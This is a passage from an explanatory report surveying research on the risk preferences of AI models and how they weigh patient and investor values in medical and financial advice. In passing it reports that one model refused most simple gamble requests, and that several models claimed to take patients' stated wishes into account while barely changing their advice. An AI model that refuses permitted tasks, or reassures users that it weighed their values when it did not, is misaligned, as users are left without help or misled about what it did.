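| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Most of the models were close to neutral when they chose for themselves. The right-hand column shows their choices for a person, which is closer to giving advice. Five models scored within 0.1 of the neutral 9.5, Gemini was slightly cautious at 9.10, and the other three would accept 17 to 22 per cent less than the gamble's average value in exchange for certainty. If Ben would accept $7,000 rather than an even chance of $20,000 or nothing, all nine models would overestimate his willingness to take risks, but Kimi K3 would come much closer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

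These figures depend on the stakes and the setting. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 gave up for certainty rose from about 10 per cent to 24 per cent. The share for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from nothing to about 8 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B hardly changed. A saver who tests a chatbot with a small sum may therefore misjudge how it treats a large one.

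The researchers also wrote more realistic scenarios about crops, medicine, transport and similar matters. Most models still chose the option with the higher average. The main exception was a decision about a teachers' pension fund, where the choice was between a certain return of about 5.5 per cent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were all strongly cautious in this scenario. In one answer, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but chose the certain one because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers. The models may share this caution because their training data contain a lot of conventional investment advice. If so, that would matter for savers like Anna.

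The scenario generally had less effect on newer models' answers. It changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 of 21 test conditions, but changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's only for the pension fund. When OpenAI models chose the option with the higher average, the share of answers that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. Older models had usually worked out the averages too, but more often based their choice on the scenario instead.

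Claude Opus 5 remained sensitive to the scenario, and its answers also varied more with the wording. The paper's text calls it the most stable model, but the figures show the reverse. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In one scenario, it refused 89 per cent of requests when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording rather than the risk.

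The study has no human participants. It uses only even odds, so it cannot show how the models would treat a small chance of ruin. Its results suggest that many recent models are close to risk-neutral by default, with several clear exceptions.

### Comparisons with human choices

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether participants had to explain their choices, and whether participants saw the odds or a list of past results. They then calculated how closely any two models' choices were correlated across these versions.

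Seven models from leading companies formed two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, chose much as if they always picked the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answer more directly, formed the other group. Correlations exceeded 0.8 within each group but were usually about 0.6 or lower between groups. For these gambles, a user would have noticed less difference switching from GPT-5.1 to DeepSeek-R1 than switching from GPT-5.1 to GPT-4.1.

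Neither group of models behaved much like people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices. But Ge and colleagues deliberately picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the higher average payoff, which exaggerates the difference. They also pooled the choices of all 360 people. One person's choices might correlate poorly with the pooled choices too, so the study shows that models differ from the typical human pattern, but not that they vary less from one another than individual people do.

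*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that, in a gambling task, models labelled GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than the human participants, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model were more risk-seeking. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) found ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all risk-averse, though to different degrees. The two studies' tasks and model versions differ too much to show a trend, but the 2025 result is hard to reconcile with all the models being close to the human average.

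Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about how closely models resemble people in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta questions that psychologists have long used to reveal biases. In a classic pair, people imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

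On six questions about preferences like this one, larger and more advanced models gave the human-like answer more often. Claude 2 did so once, Claude 3 Haiku three times and Claude 3 Opus four times. But on ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. The Gemini family's preferences were more human-like than the ChatGPT family's.

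Bini and colleagues' results may conflict with the later studies because they tested different models. Bini and colleagues began in 2023 and tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, whereas the models whose choices most closely follow calculated payoffs are newer and trained for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also found that the more conversational models were somewhat closer to people.

Bini and colleagues define "human-like" as agreeing with the majority of participants. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score perfectly while representing none of the people who chose differently.

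### Filling in an investor's questionnaire

Financial firms usually measure a client's risk attitude with a questionnaire. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave the American broker Charles Schwab's questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, 100 times each. Two questions cover how long the investor can wait, and five cover risk, including how the investor would react to a loss. The researchers told the models to imagine they were individual investors and later added details about the investor. The table gives the average risk scores, where a higher score means more willingness to take risk.

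| Investor described in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |

When the prompt gave no details about the investor, all three models answered as moderate or moderately aggressive investors. Gemini gave the same risk answers throughout, while GPT-4o varied most. The largest gap between the models' average scores was 5 points, though Cho and colleagues stress that the differences between models were statistically significant. Changing the investor in the prompt from risk-averse to risk-seeking moved the scores by 24 to 30 points, about five times the largest gap between models.

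That is encouraging for Anna and Ben if they describe their attitudes to risk, but less so if they mention other things about themselves. Llama gave an investor with no experience a lower score than one described as risk-averse, and both Gemini and Llama did the same for an investor with below-average wealth. Some of this follows from the questionnaire, which asks about investment knowledge and past holdings. People with less money may also be less able to absorb a loss. But Anna could be new to investing and still want to take risks, and a chatbot that relied on her inexperience might treat her like Ben.

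Each model played an investor rather than advising one, so the results do not show whether its advice to clients would change too. The study also has no human scores for comparison, and its models date from 2024.

### Whether training for safety makes models cautious

Sun and colleagues attribute the narrow band they saw to alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model's behaviour match human values. They suggest that this training averages human feedback into a single, moderate attitude. They did not test this because they had no versions of the models from before and after alignment.

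In a more direct experiment, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) first measured the risk preferences of 50 models in five ways and found large differences. When the models rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, their average answers ranged from 0 for one model to 8.11 for another. Models rated as safer by an outside ranking tended to be more cautious, but the safety ranking accounted for only 8 or 9 per cent of the variation in the models' risk rankings on the two tasks with reported figures.

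The researchers then trained five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, paired with bad ones. Mistral-7B, a small model that had received little such training, changed the most.

| Task | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Rate willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet any part of $10 on a favourable gamble | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Choose among six gambles (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
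| Divide money between a share fund and bonds (10 is all shares) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The gamble in the second row has a 67 per cent chance of losing the bet and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times as much. It gains 15.5 cents per dollar bet on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. After training, Mistral bet almost nothing. Even when told to be risk-loving, the retrained model gave the share fund a score of only 3.92, compared with 7.23 from the original model under the same instruction.

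This may reflect a new preference for safety or a less capable model. The retrained Mistral bet nothing whether the researchers told it to be bold, neutral or cautious, which looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a considered attitude. Its accuracy on a sentiment recognition test also fell from 70 to 17 per cent, although its score on IQ questions barely changed. Training another copy on the same number of neutral examples would help separate the effect of the ethical content from the effect of retraining itself.

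GPT-4o hardly changed, probably because it already chose the preferred answers to more than 90 per cent of the ethical questions. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score lowers the amount of risk it takes by 2 to 8 per cent. They used hundreds of answers from each model, but the estimate may not hold for other models because it relies on changes in the ethics scores of only five, and Mistral's change was by far the largest.

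Evidence from newer models suggests that other parts of training can have the opposite effect. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token gamble, OpenAI's full-size models moved from a cautious 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to a neutral 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models and found that training in mathematical reasoning best explained which ones behaved as if they were calculating payoffs. Other stages of training seemed to matter little. If several companies train their models heavily in mathematics, the models' default behaviour could become similar without any averaging of human preferences.

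### Guessing as a sign of boldness

Tests of factual knowledge give another indication of how much models vary. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, created a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers but lets a model admit it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 300 has a rate of 100 out of 400, or 25 per cent.

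In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models differ widely on this measure. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra.

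Guessing is only a partial proxy for risk attitude, because it also reflects how accurately a model estimates its chance of being right. Suppose two models answer whenever they estimate at least a 70 per cent chance of being right. If one estimates accurately and the other is overconfident, the overconfident one will guess wrongly more often, even though both apply the same rule. To compare their attitudes to risk, a researcher would need each model's estimate of its chances, just as Sun and colleagues needed a danger rating.

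Training may also reward guessing for reasons unrelated to risk. As Artificial Analysis points out, a test that gives credit for correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. A model trained to score well on such tests could guess freely about history and still recommend cautious portfolios. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, guessed on half of the questions it could not answer but refused many of the simple gambles Mikaelson and colleagues offered it.

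## Medical cases: models, physicians and patients' stated wishes

A patient choosing between treatments is in much the same position as Anna or Ben, except that a physician is supposed to find out what the patient wants. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes this ideal of shared decision-making. The patient and a health professional first establish that there is a choice to make, then discuss the options and what each would mean for the patient, and finally settle on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. Chatbots now do part of this work, and researchers usually judge them against physicians. But physicians disagree with each other and with their patients, which makes them an awkward standard.

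### Why physicians disagree

Better evidence would settle only some of these disagreements. Medical ethics commonly relies on four principles: autonomy (letting patients decide their own care), beneficence (doing what is best for them), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing the patient's good fairly against other people's). The principles often conflict, and the framework deliberately does not rank them. Two physicians who agree on a patient's prognosis can therefore recommend different treatments.

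Physicians also differ in what they would want for themselves. *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?* asked 296 specialists to imagine having a terminal illness. About 76 per cent would refuse long-term mechanical ventilation, but 24 per cent would accept it.

Physicians' opinions about treatment affect the care that patients receive. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did.

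*Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* compared the preferences of people with metastatic pancreatic cancer with those of their own oncologists. After using an online decision aid, 37 per cent of the patients (plausibly between 25 and 51 per cent) preferred a different first treatment from the one their oncologist preferred. The disagreement was mostly in one direction. Only 7 per cent of patients who wanted FOLFIRINOX, an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs, had an oncologist who disagreed, compared with 90 per cent of the very small group who wanted supportive care without chemotherapy. A chatbot that copied these oncologists perfectly would have gone against the wishes of nearly all the patients who wanted no chemotherapy.

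### Inferring values from choices

Chandak and colleagues' 50 clinical cases are part of ValuePrism, an instrument that estimates how much weight a decision-maker gives to each of the four principles. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed and edited many of the rest. In January 2026 the researchers gave the cases to 12 models, ten times each, and told them to advise the patient as an experienced physician and choose one of two options. Twenty-five American physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, answered the same cases once.

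One case concerns a girl born at 25 weeks who is still on a ventilator two days later. Scans show severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability, but it is too early to know how severe. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Hospital policy and state law permit either.

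Each option in a case has a tag for every principle: +1 if the option promotes it, −1 if it violates it, and 0 if it is neutral. Suppose that continuing treatment promotes autonomy, because it follows the parents' wishes, and violates nonmaleficence, because the procedures are painful. Suppose also that comfort care does the reverse and that the other two principles are not at stake. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence, so the statistical model is

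log-odds of continuing treatment = 2 × (weight on autonomy) − 2 × (weight on nonmaleficence).

The researchers fitted four weights to each decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases. They turned the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent, with each share proportional to e^(weight ÷ 0.262). They chose 0.262 because it worked best on simulated decision-makers whose true priorities they knew. The table shows the shares for the physicians' pooled votes and for four of the models.

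| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

The physicians and GPT-5.2 differ by 38 percentage points in their shares for autonomy, but by only 23 points in their predicted probability of continuing the newborn's treatment. The physicians' shares imply that their weights on autonomy and nonmaleficence differ by 0.262 × ln(43.7 ÷ 14.8), or 0.284. The log-odds of continuing treatment are then 0.567, a probability of 64 per cent. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 41 per cent.

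### Each model repeats its choice

A prediction of 41 per cent also describes GPT-5.2's behaviour poorly, because the models rarely change their recommendation when given the same case again. Chandak and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all of a model's answers to a case are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The median across cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases.

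The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 per cent of their votes. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians, since the average correlation between the models' variation and the physicians' disagreement was almost exactly zero. Every model therefore failed Sorensen and colleagues' distributional standard.

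The instruction to choose did not cause this consistency. When the researchers removed it and retested ten of the models, 99 per cent of responses still recommended one of the two options, and the models repeated their recommendations about as often as before.

The models' explanations were much broader than their recommendations. On average, the explanations mentioned 86 per cent of the principles at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. A parent who asked about the newborn would probably read a fair account of both sides and then get the same recommendation as every other parent who asked that model.

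Such consistency in one physician would reassure most patients, but the panel's votes suggest that many of these cases have no single right answer.

### Whether the models differ from one another

Chandak and colleagues measured the distance between the value profiles of each pair of models and each pair of physicians, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.0998 between models and 0.1135 between physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the sampled models show substantial diversity, with no evidence of a monoculture in values.

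The models and physicians may still differ in diversity. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models could be anywhere from about half as diverse as the physicians to about a third more diverse.

The recommendations, unlike the value profiles, suggest that the models are more alike than the physicians. Two models chose the same option in 60 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the pair, whereas two physicians did so in 38 to 82 per cent. Chandak and colleagues correctly point out that models can agree on many cases and still have different priorities, and the weak link between weights and choices in the newborn's case helps to explain how. But patients receive recommendations, not value profiles, so the agreement rates are the better guide to whether a second chatbot would give them different advice.

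A measure of average distance can also hide a shared leaning. Chandak and colleagues flag four models (GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro) as outliers because they gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the weight, compared with 44 per cent for the pooled physicians. The models differ mainly in what they weight more heavily than autonomy, but all 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 individual physicians.

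The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. When eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and the researchers recalculated the profiles, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, with GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still furthest away. Fifty choices are also too few to estimate one physician's priorities precisely, and the researchers could not distinguish the profiles of 14 of the 25 physicians from equal weighting. A second analysis, which pulls noisy individual estimates towards their group's average, made the physicians look more alike. It put eight models outside the physicians' usual range, each with a probability of at least 88 per cent. The researchers suggest this happened partly because each physician answered every case only once.

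Profiles can also change between versions. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with GPT-5.2, autonomy's share had doubled to 12 per cent, justice's had fallen by more than half, and the usual recommendation had changed in 6 of the 50 cases. Beneficence still dominated, at 69 per cent, and the newer model was even more consistent.

### Other comparisons with physicians

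A larger study found much less variety between models. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases, and every model favoured justice over the other three principles. The models usually interpreted justice as giving everyone an equal share of resources, even when one patient's need was greater.

This appears to contradict ValuePrism, in which justice received between 5 and 45 per cent of the weight, but the two sets of cases differ. In rare-disease cases, questions of fairness come up constantly because treatments can cost more than $2 million a dose and places in trials are scarce. A committee made the decision in about 60 per cent of the cases that identified a decision-maker. The models favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but shifted towards beneficence when clinicians were deciding and towards autonomy when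 the patient was. The overall preference for justice may therefore partly reflect how many of the cases involved committees. The result suggests that a patient could change the advice as much by saying "this is my decision" as by saying what they want.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 physicians who had rated, in a 2017 survey, how likely they were to discuss various preventive services, such as screening or help with diet, during a visit. The models answered the same questions while playing physicians matched to the originals in age, sex and experience. Where physicians largely agreed on whether to raise a service, the models agreed with them 94 per cent of the time. Where between 25 and 75 per cent of physicians would have raised it, the models did so only 21 per cent of the time.

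Models that matched the physicians exactly would have scored somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, so the 21 per cent is not an accuracy score. It shows that the models mostly answered "no" where the physicians were divided. The difference was largest for advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits, which 38 per cent of the physicians but only 9 per cent of the simulated ones would have prioritised. The models' ratings also varied much less than the physicians' did, although each model simulated 137 different people. The uniformity was also medically undesirable here, because physicians already neglect lifestyle advice relative to its benefit.

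*Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* shows a similar divide. GPT-5.5 agreed with a hospital team more closely on drug treatments that follow guidelines than on surgery, which requires more individual planning. Models agree with physicians most where guidelines leave the least room for a patient's preferences.

### One model at the point of care

Chandak and colleagues argue that even if the 12 models are as diverse as physicians, this does little for an individual patient, because the patient encounters only the model that a hospital or app has installed. They call this danger a deployment monoculture. In a case that splits the panel 18 to 7, 1,000 patients who each saw a randomly chosen member would receive one recommendation about 720 times and the other about 280 times. If they all asked the same model, they would probably all receive the same recommendation.

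The 280 patients are not necessarily the ones who want the less common option, as the pancreatic cancer study shows. With many physicians available, a dissatisfied patient can look for another one. Chandak and colleagues note that patients can also hear other views from the team treating them. But a patient who asks the same chatbot again will nearly always get the same answer. To get a different one, the patient has to know that other models might answer differently, or the hospital has to consult several models and decide how to combine their advice.

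The alternative is for the one available model to adapt. ValuePrism was not designed to test this, but one of its checks rewrote the parts of each case that carried ethical weight, for example by changing a patient who prefers treatment A into one who prefers treatment B. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then departed from their usual recommendation 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they answered the original case again. Rewording the same passages without changing their meaning had little effect, so the models were responding to the content. They still kept their usual recommendation in about three-quarters of trials with the altered cases, though some of those recommendations may have been right under either description.

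### Telling the model what the patient wants

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested the effect of a stated wish more directly. The study used two short cases based on records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. One patient was receiving chemotherapy but had no primary care physician, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case either one of 12 statements of preference or a note that the patient had stated none, then gave each version once to each of four models, for a total of 104 trials.

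Some statements implied more aggressive treatment, for example that the patient was willing to take higher risks for a better outcome. Others implied less aggressive treatment, for example that the patient preferred the safest option even if it might help less. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

When no preference was stated, ratings averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. In every trial with a preference, the models reported acknowledging it. Yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 points on average for Gemini, 0.6 for GPT-5.2, 0.7 for Claude and 1.1 for DeepSeek. Basu concludes that a model can reassure patients that it has considered their values while barely changing its recommendation.

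The paper mistakenly describes these movements as 3 to 7 per cent of the largest possible shift. The largest possible shift on a five-point scale is 4 points, so movements of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13 to 27 per cent of it. The lower figures come from dividing by 4 twice.

Even 13 to 27 per cent understates how far the models moved. Four of the 12 statements, such as wanting a simple plan or wanting to hear all the options, were not expected to affect aggressiveness but still count towards the average. A model whose default is 2 also cannot move 4 points, because it can fall by only 1 or rise by 3. Adding the published shifts to each model's default shows the effect of the four statements about risk and length of life more clearly.

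| Model | No preference | Accepts higher risks | Wants the safest option | Puts longevity first | Puts quality of life first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The models look fairly steerable on these questions. Their ratings differed by 2 to 3 points, out of a possible 4, between a patient who accepts higher risks and one who wants the safest option. Their default ratings were up to 1.5 points apart, but all four models gave a rating of 4.0 when the patient accepted higher risks or put longevity first. Patients should want this kind of similarity, because it came from the models adapting to the same patient.

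The models adapted much less when patients said they needed a cost-effective option. Their ratings moved by only a quarter of a point on average, and Claude's and Gemini's did not move at all. This is discouraging for patients on Medicaid, though a cheaper treatment is not always less aggressive.

The experiment was very small. Each cell in the table averages at most two answers, and three cells rest on a single answer because the other was unreadable. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked the ratings. A model could recommend the same treatment to a bold patient and a cautious one but rate it as more aggressive for the bold one, and the table would then wrongly show adaptation. The perfect score for acknowledgement is unsurprising because the models had instructions to take account of any stated preferences and to report whether they had done so. Finally, a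 patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever they think about risk.

### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then changed GPT-5.2's instructions to try to make it more responsive, testing only the case of the patient with chest discomfort. Under the original prompt, its ratings moved by 0.67 points on average. Eight of the statements implied a direction, and the ratings moved in that direction for four of them.

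| Change to the prompt | Average movement | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment against several criteria | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient wanted the opposite | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Study examples of how values should alter advice | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Send the recommendation to an "ethics auditor" | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
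| Report its own default values first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect, and the best two gained only one statement out of eight. The auditor, a second request to the model, could not have helped, because Basu recorded its criticisms but never used them to revise the recommendation. GPT-5.2 also had little room to become more aggressive in this case, since its default was already 4 out of 5. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well such prompts could work, but it suggests that making a model write out a patient's values will not necessarily make it act on them.

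### When patients describe their fears

Patients rarely summarise their values in one sentence and are more likely to say that they are frightened. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Treatment can prevent a rupture but has its own risks. A specialist team had recommended treatment in 18 of the cases and observation in the other 49.

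The researchers presented each case in a clinician's words, then in the patient's voice without emotion, and then with an added sentence about the patient's anxiety about having treatment or leaving the aneurysm alone. They ran each version five times and took the most common answer. The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model advised to have treatment, with the number of non-committal answers in brackets.

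| Model | Clinician's description | Patient, no emotion | Anxious about treatment | Anxious about no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 (0) | 29 (0) | 29 (1) | 32 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 (0) | 24 (4) | 15 (13) | 19 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 (0) | 21 (4) | 24 (1) | 20 (6) |

The three models responded quite differently. ChatGPT recommended treatment more often than the specialists did, regardless of how the patient felt. Claude often became non-committal when a patient feared treatment, in ten cases switching from a recommendation to treat. Gemini changed most when the patient replaced the clinician as narrator, although the medical facts were the same. It then recommended treatment slightly more often to patients who feared treatment than to those who feared going without it.

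Gemini's tone changed far more than its advice. It began by expressing empathy in 85 per cent of its answers to patients who feared leaving the aneurysm untreated, compared with 40 per cent for those who feared treatment. A patient could easily mistake this empathy for a sign that the advice took their fear into account.

Narayan and colleagues count a change as harmful if it moves the model away from the specialists' decision. By that standard, adding anxiety was harmful in 18 cases and helpful in 10. But a patient's fear may rest on an exaggerated idea of the danger, which better information could correct, or it may express a settled wish to avoid surgery, in which case departing from the specialists' decision could be right. Telling these apart requires asking the patient. Claude's refusal to commit would be good practice if it led to such a question, but unhelpful if the conversation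 ended there.

Models can also respond to details that should make no difference. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared 226,191 model responses with 7,356 physician judgements on whether patients could manage at home, needed to be seen in person or needed further medical resources. Changing the patient's gender or the tone of the message, but not the clinical situation, altered the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. Frequent changes in a model's advice are therefore a sign of steerability only if they follow from what the patient wants.

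### Labels for a model's values

If models have different defaults, hospitals and patients could at least be told what those defaults are. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has proposed labels for this purpose, called "Values In the Model". Kohane also worked on ValuePrism and the rare disease study.

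*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises the proposal with the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer suggests waiting and trying physical therapy. A clinician could defend either recommendation, and the patient cannot see the financial interest behind it. The developer would supply part of the label by disclosing any viewpoint the system was built to serve. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of difficult cases and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. A label might show that a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment, or that its choices match those of insurers more often than those of patients.

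The experiments with ValuePrism and stated preferences suggest that such labels would be hard to write. A label for GPT-5.2 would already be out of date for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Basu's experiment, GPT-5.2's default was 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient, so a single score for the model would have misled both patients. A new set of tags changed the top principle for half of the ValuePrism models, so a label reading "puts beneficence first" would be more precise than the method can yet support. Reference groups also vary. ValuePrism's physicians all practise in the United States, whereas Kohane's Human Values Project, described in Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?*, aims to compare models with clinical decisions in rural India and in Chinese and American cities.

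A label would also need to give both a model's default and how much its ratings change with the patient's stated wishes, because for a patient with unusual wishes, that change matters most. In Basu's results, Claude and Gemini had identical average defaults, but when the patient put quality of life first, Claude's rating fell by half a point and Gemini's did not change.

### What written cases leave out

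The cases in these experiments are vignettes, short written descriptions that supply all the relevant facts. Most also state the patient's wishes, so a model could score perfectly on Basu's test without asking a patient what they want. In a clinic, finding out those wishes is much of the work, and patients may not have any until someone explains the options. The patients with pancreatic cancer formed their preferences with the help of a consultation and a decision aid, and 95 per cent of the clinicians surveyed thought it useful and feasible to build in a pause before deciding.

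ValuePrism also removes ways out of a dilemma that clinicians routinely use. Its cases rule out an obvious third option, and the model cannot request another test, consult a colleague or negotiate with the family. The newborn's case states that a time-limited trial of treatment is not feasible, although elsewhere such a trial might satisfy both the parents and the clinicians. These restrictions make choices comparable but may also make models and physicians look more rigid than they are in practice.

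How a clinician presents an option can matter as much as which option they recommend. In interviews for *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions*, some clinicians described offering a treatment while explaining that they did not expect it to change the outcome. A study that records only the final choice would not capture the influence of that explanation.

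None of these experiments followed a patient who acted on the advice, so they cannot show whether people accept a model's recommendation, whether a physician later corrects it, or whether the patient is happy with the result. Studies of AI in actual shared decisions are still few and varied. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a review of 39 publications on planning care with AI, which were too different to combine into one estimate of benefit. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors.

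## Financial advice: audits with invented and real client profiles

In Basu's medical cases, some of the patients' stated wishes barely changed the models' ratings. Researchers who audit investment advice have found nearly the opposite problem. Models often follow a client's stated attitude to risk so closely that other facts about the client matter little, and a client who ticks the neighbouring box on a form can get a very different portfolio. Whether this is a fault depends on what the advice is supposed to fit.

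### Willingness and capacity

Financial regulation imposes a duty of suitability. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) say a suitable recommendation has to reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon (how long until they need the money) and liquidity needs (how much they may have to withdraw at short notice). They divide these into willingness to take risk, which covers tolerance and goals, and capacity for risk, which covers financial resources, horizon and liquidity.

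Anna and Ben have about the same capacity for risk but differ in their willingness to take it. If Anna needed the money next spring for a deposit on a house, she would be just as willing to take risks, but she might be unable to buy the house if her investments fell by a third. If Ben inherited a fortune, he could easily afford to lose the $50,000 but might still hate the idea.

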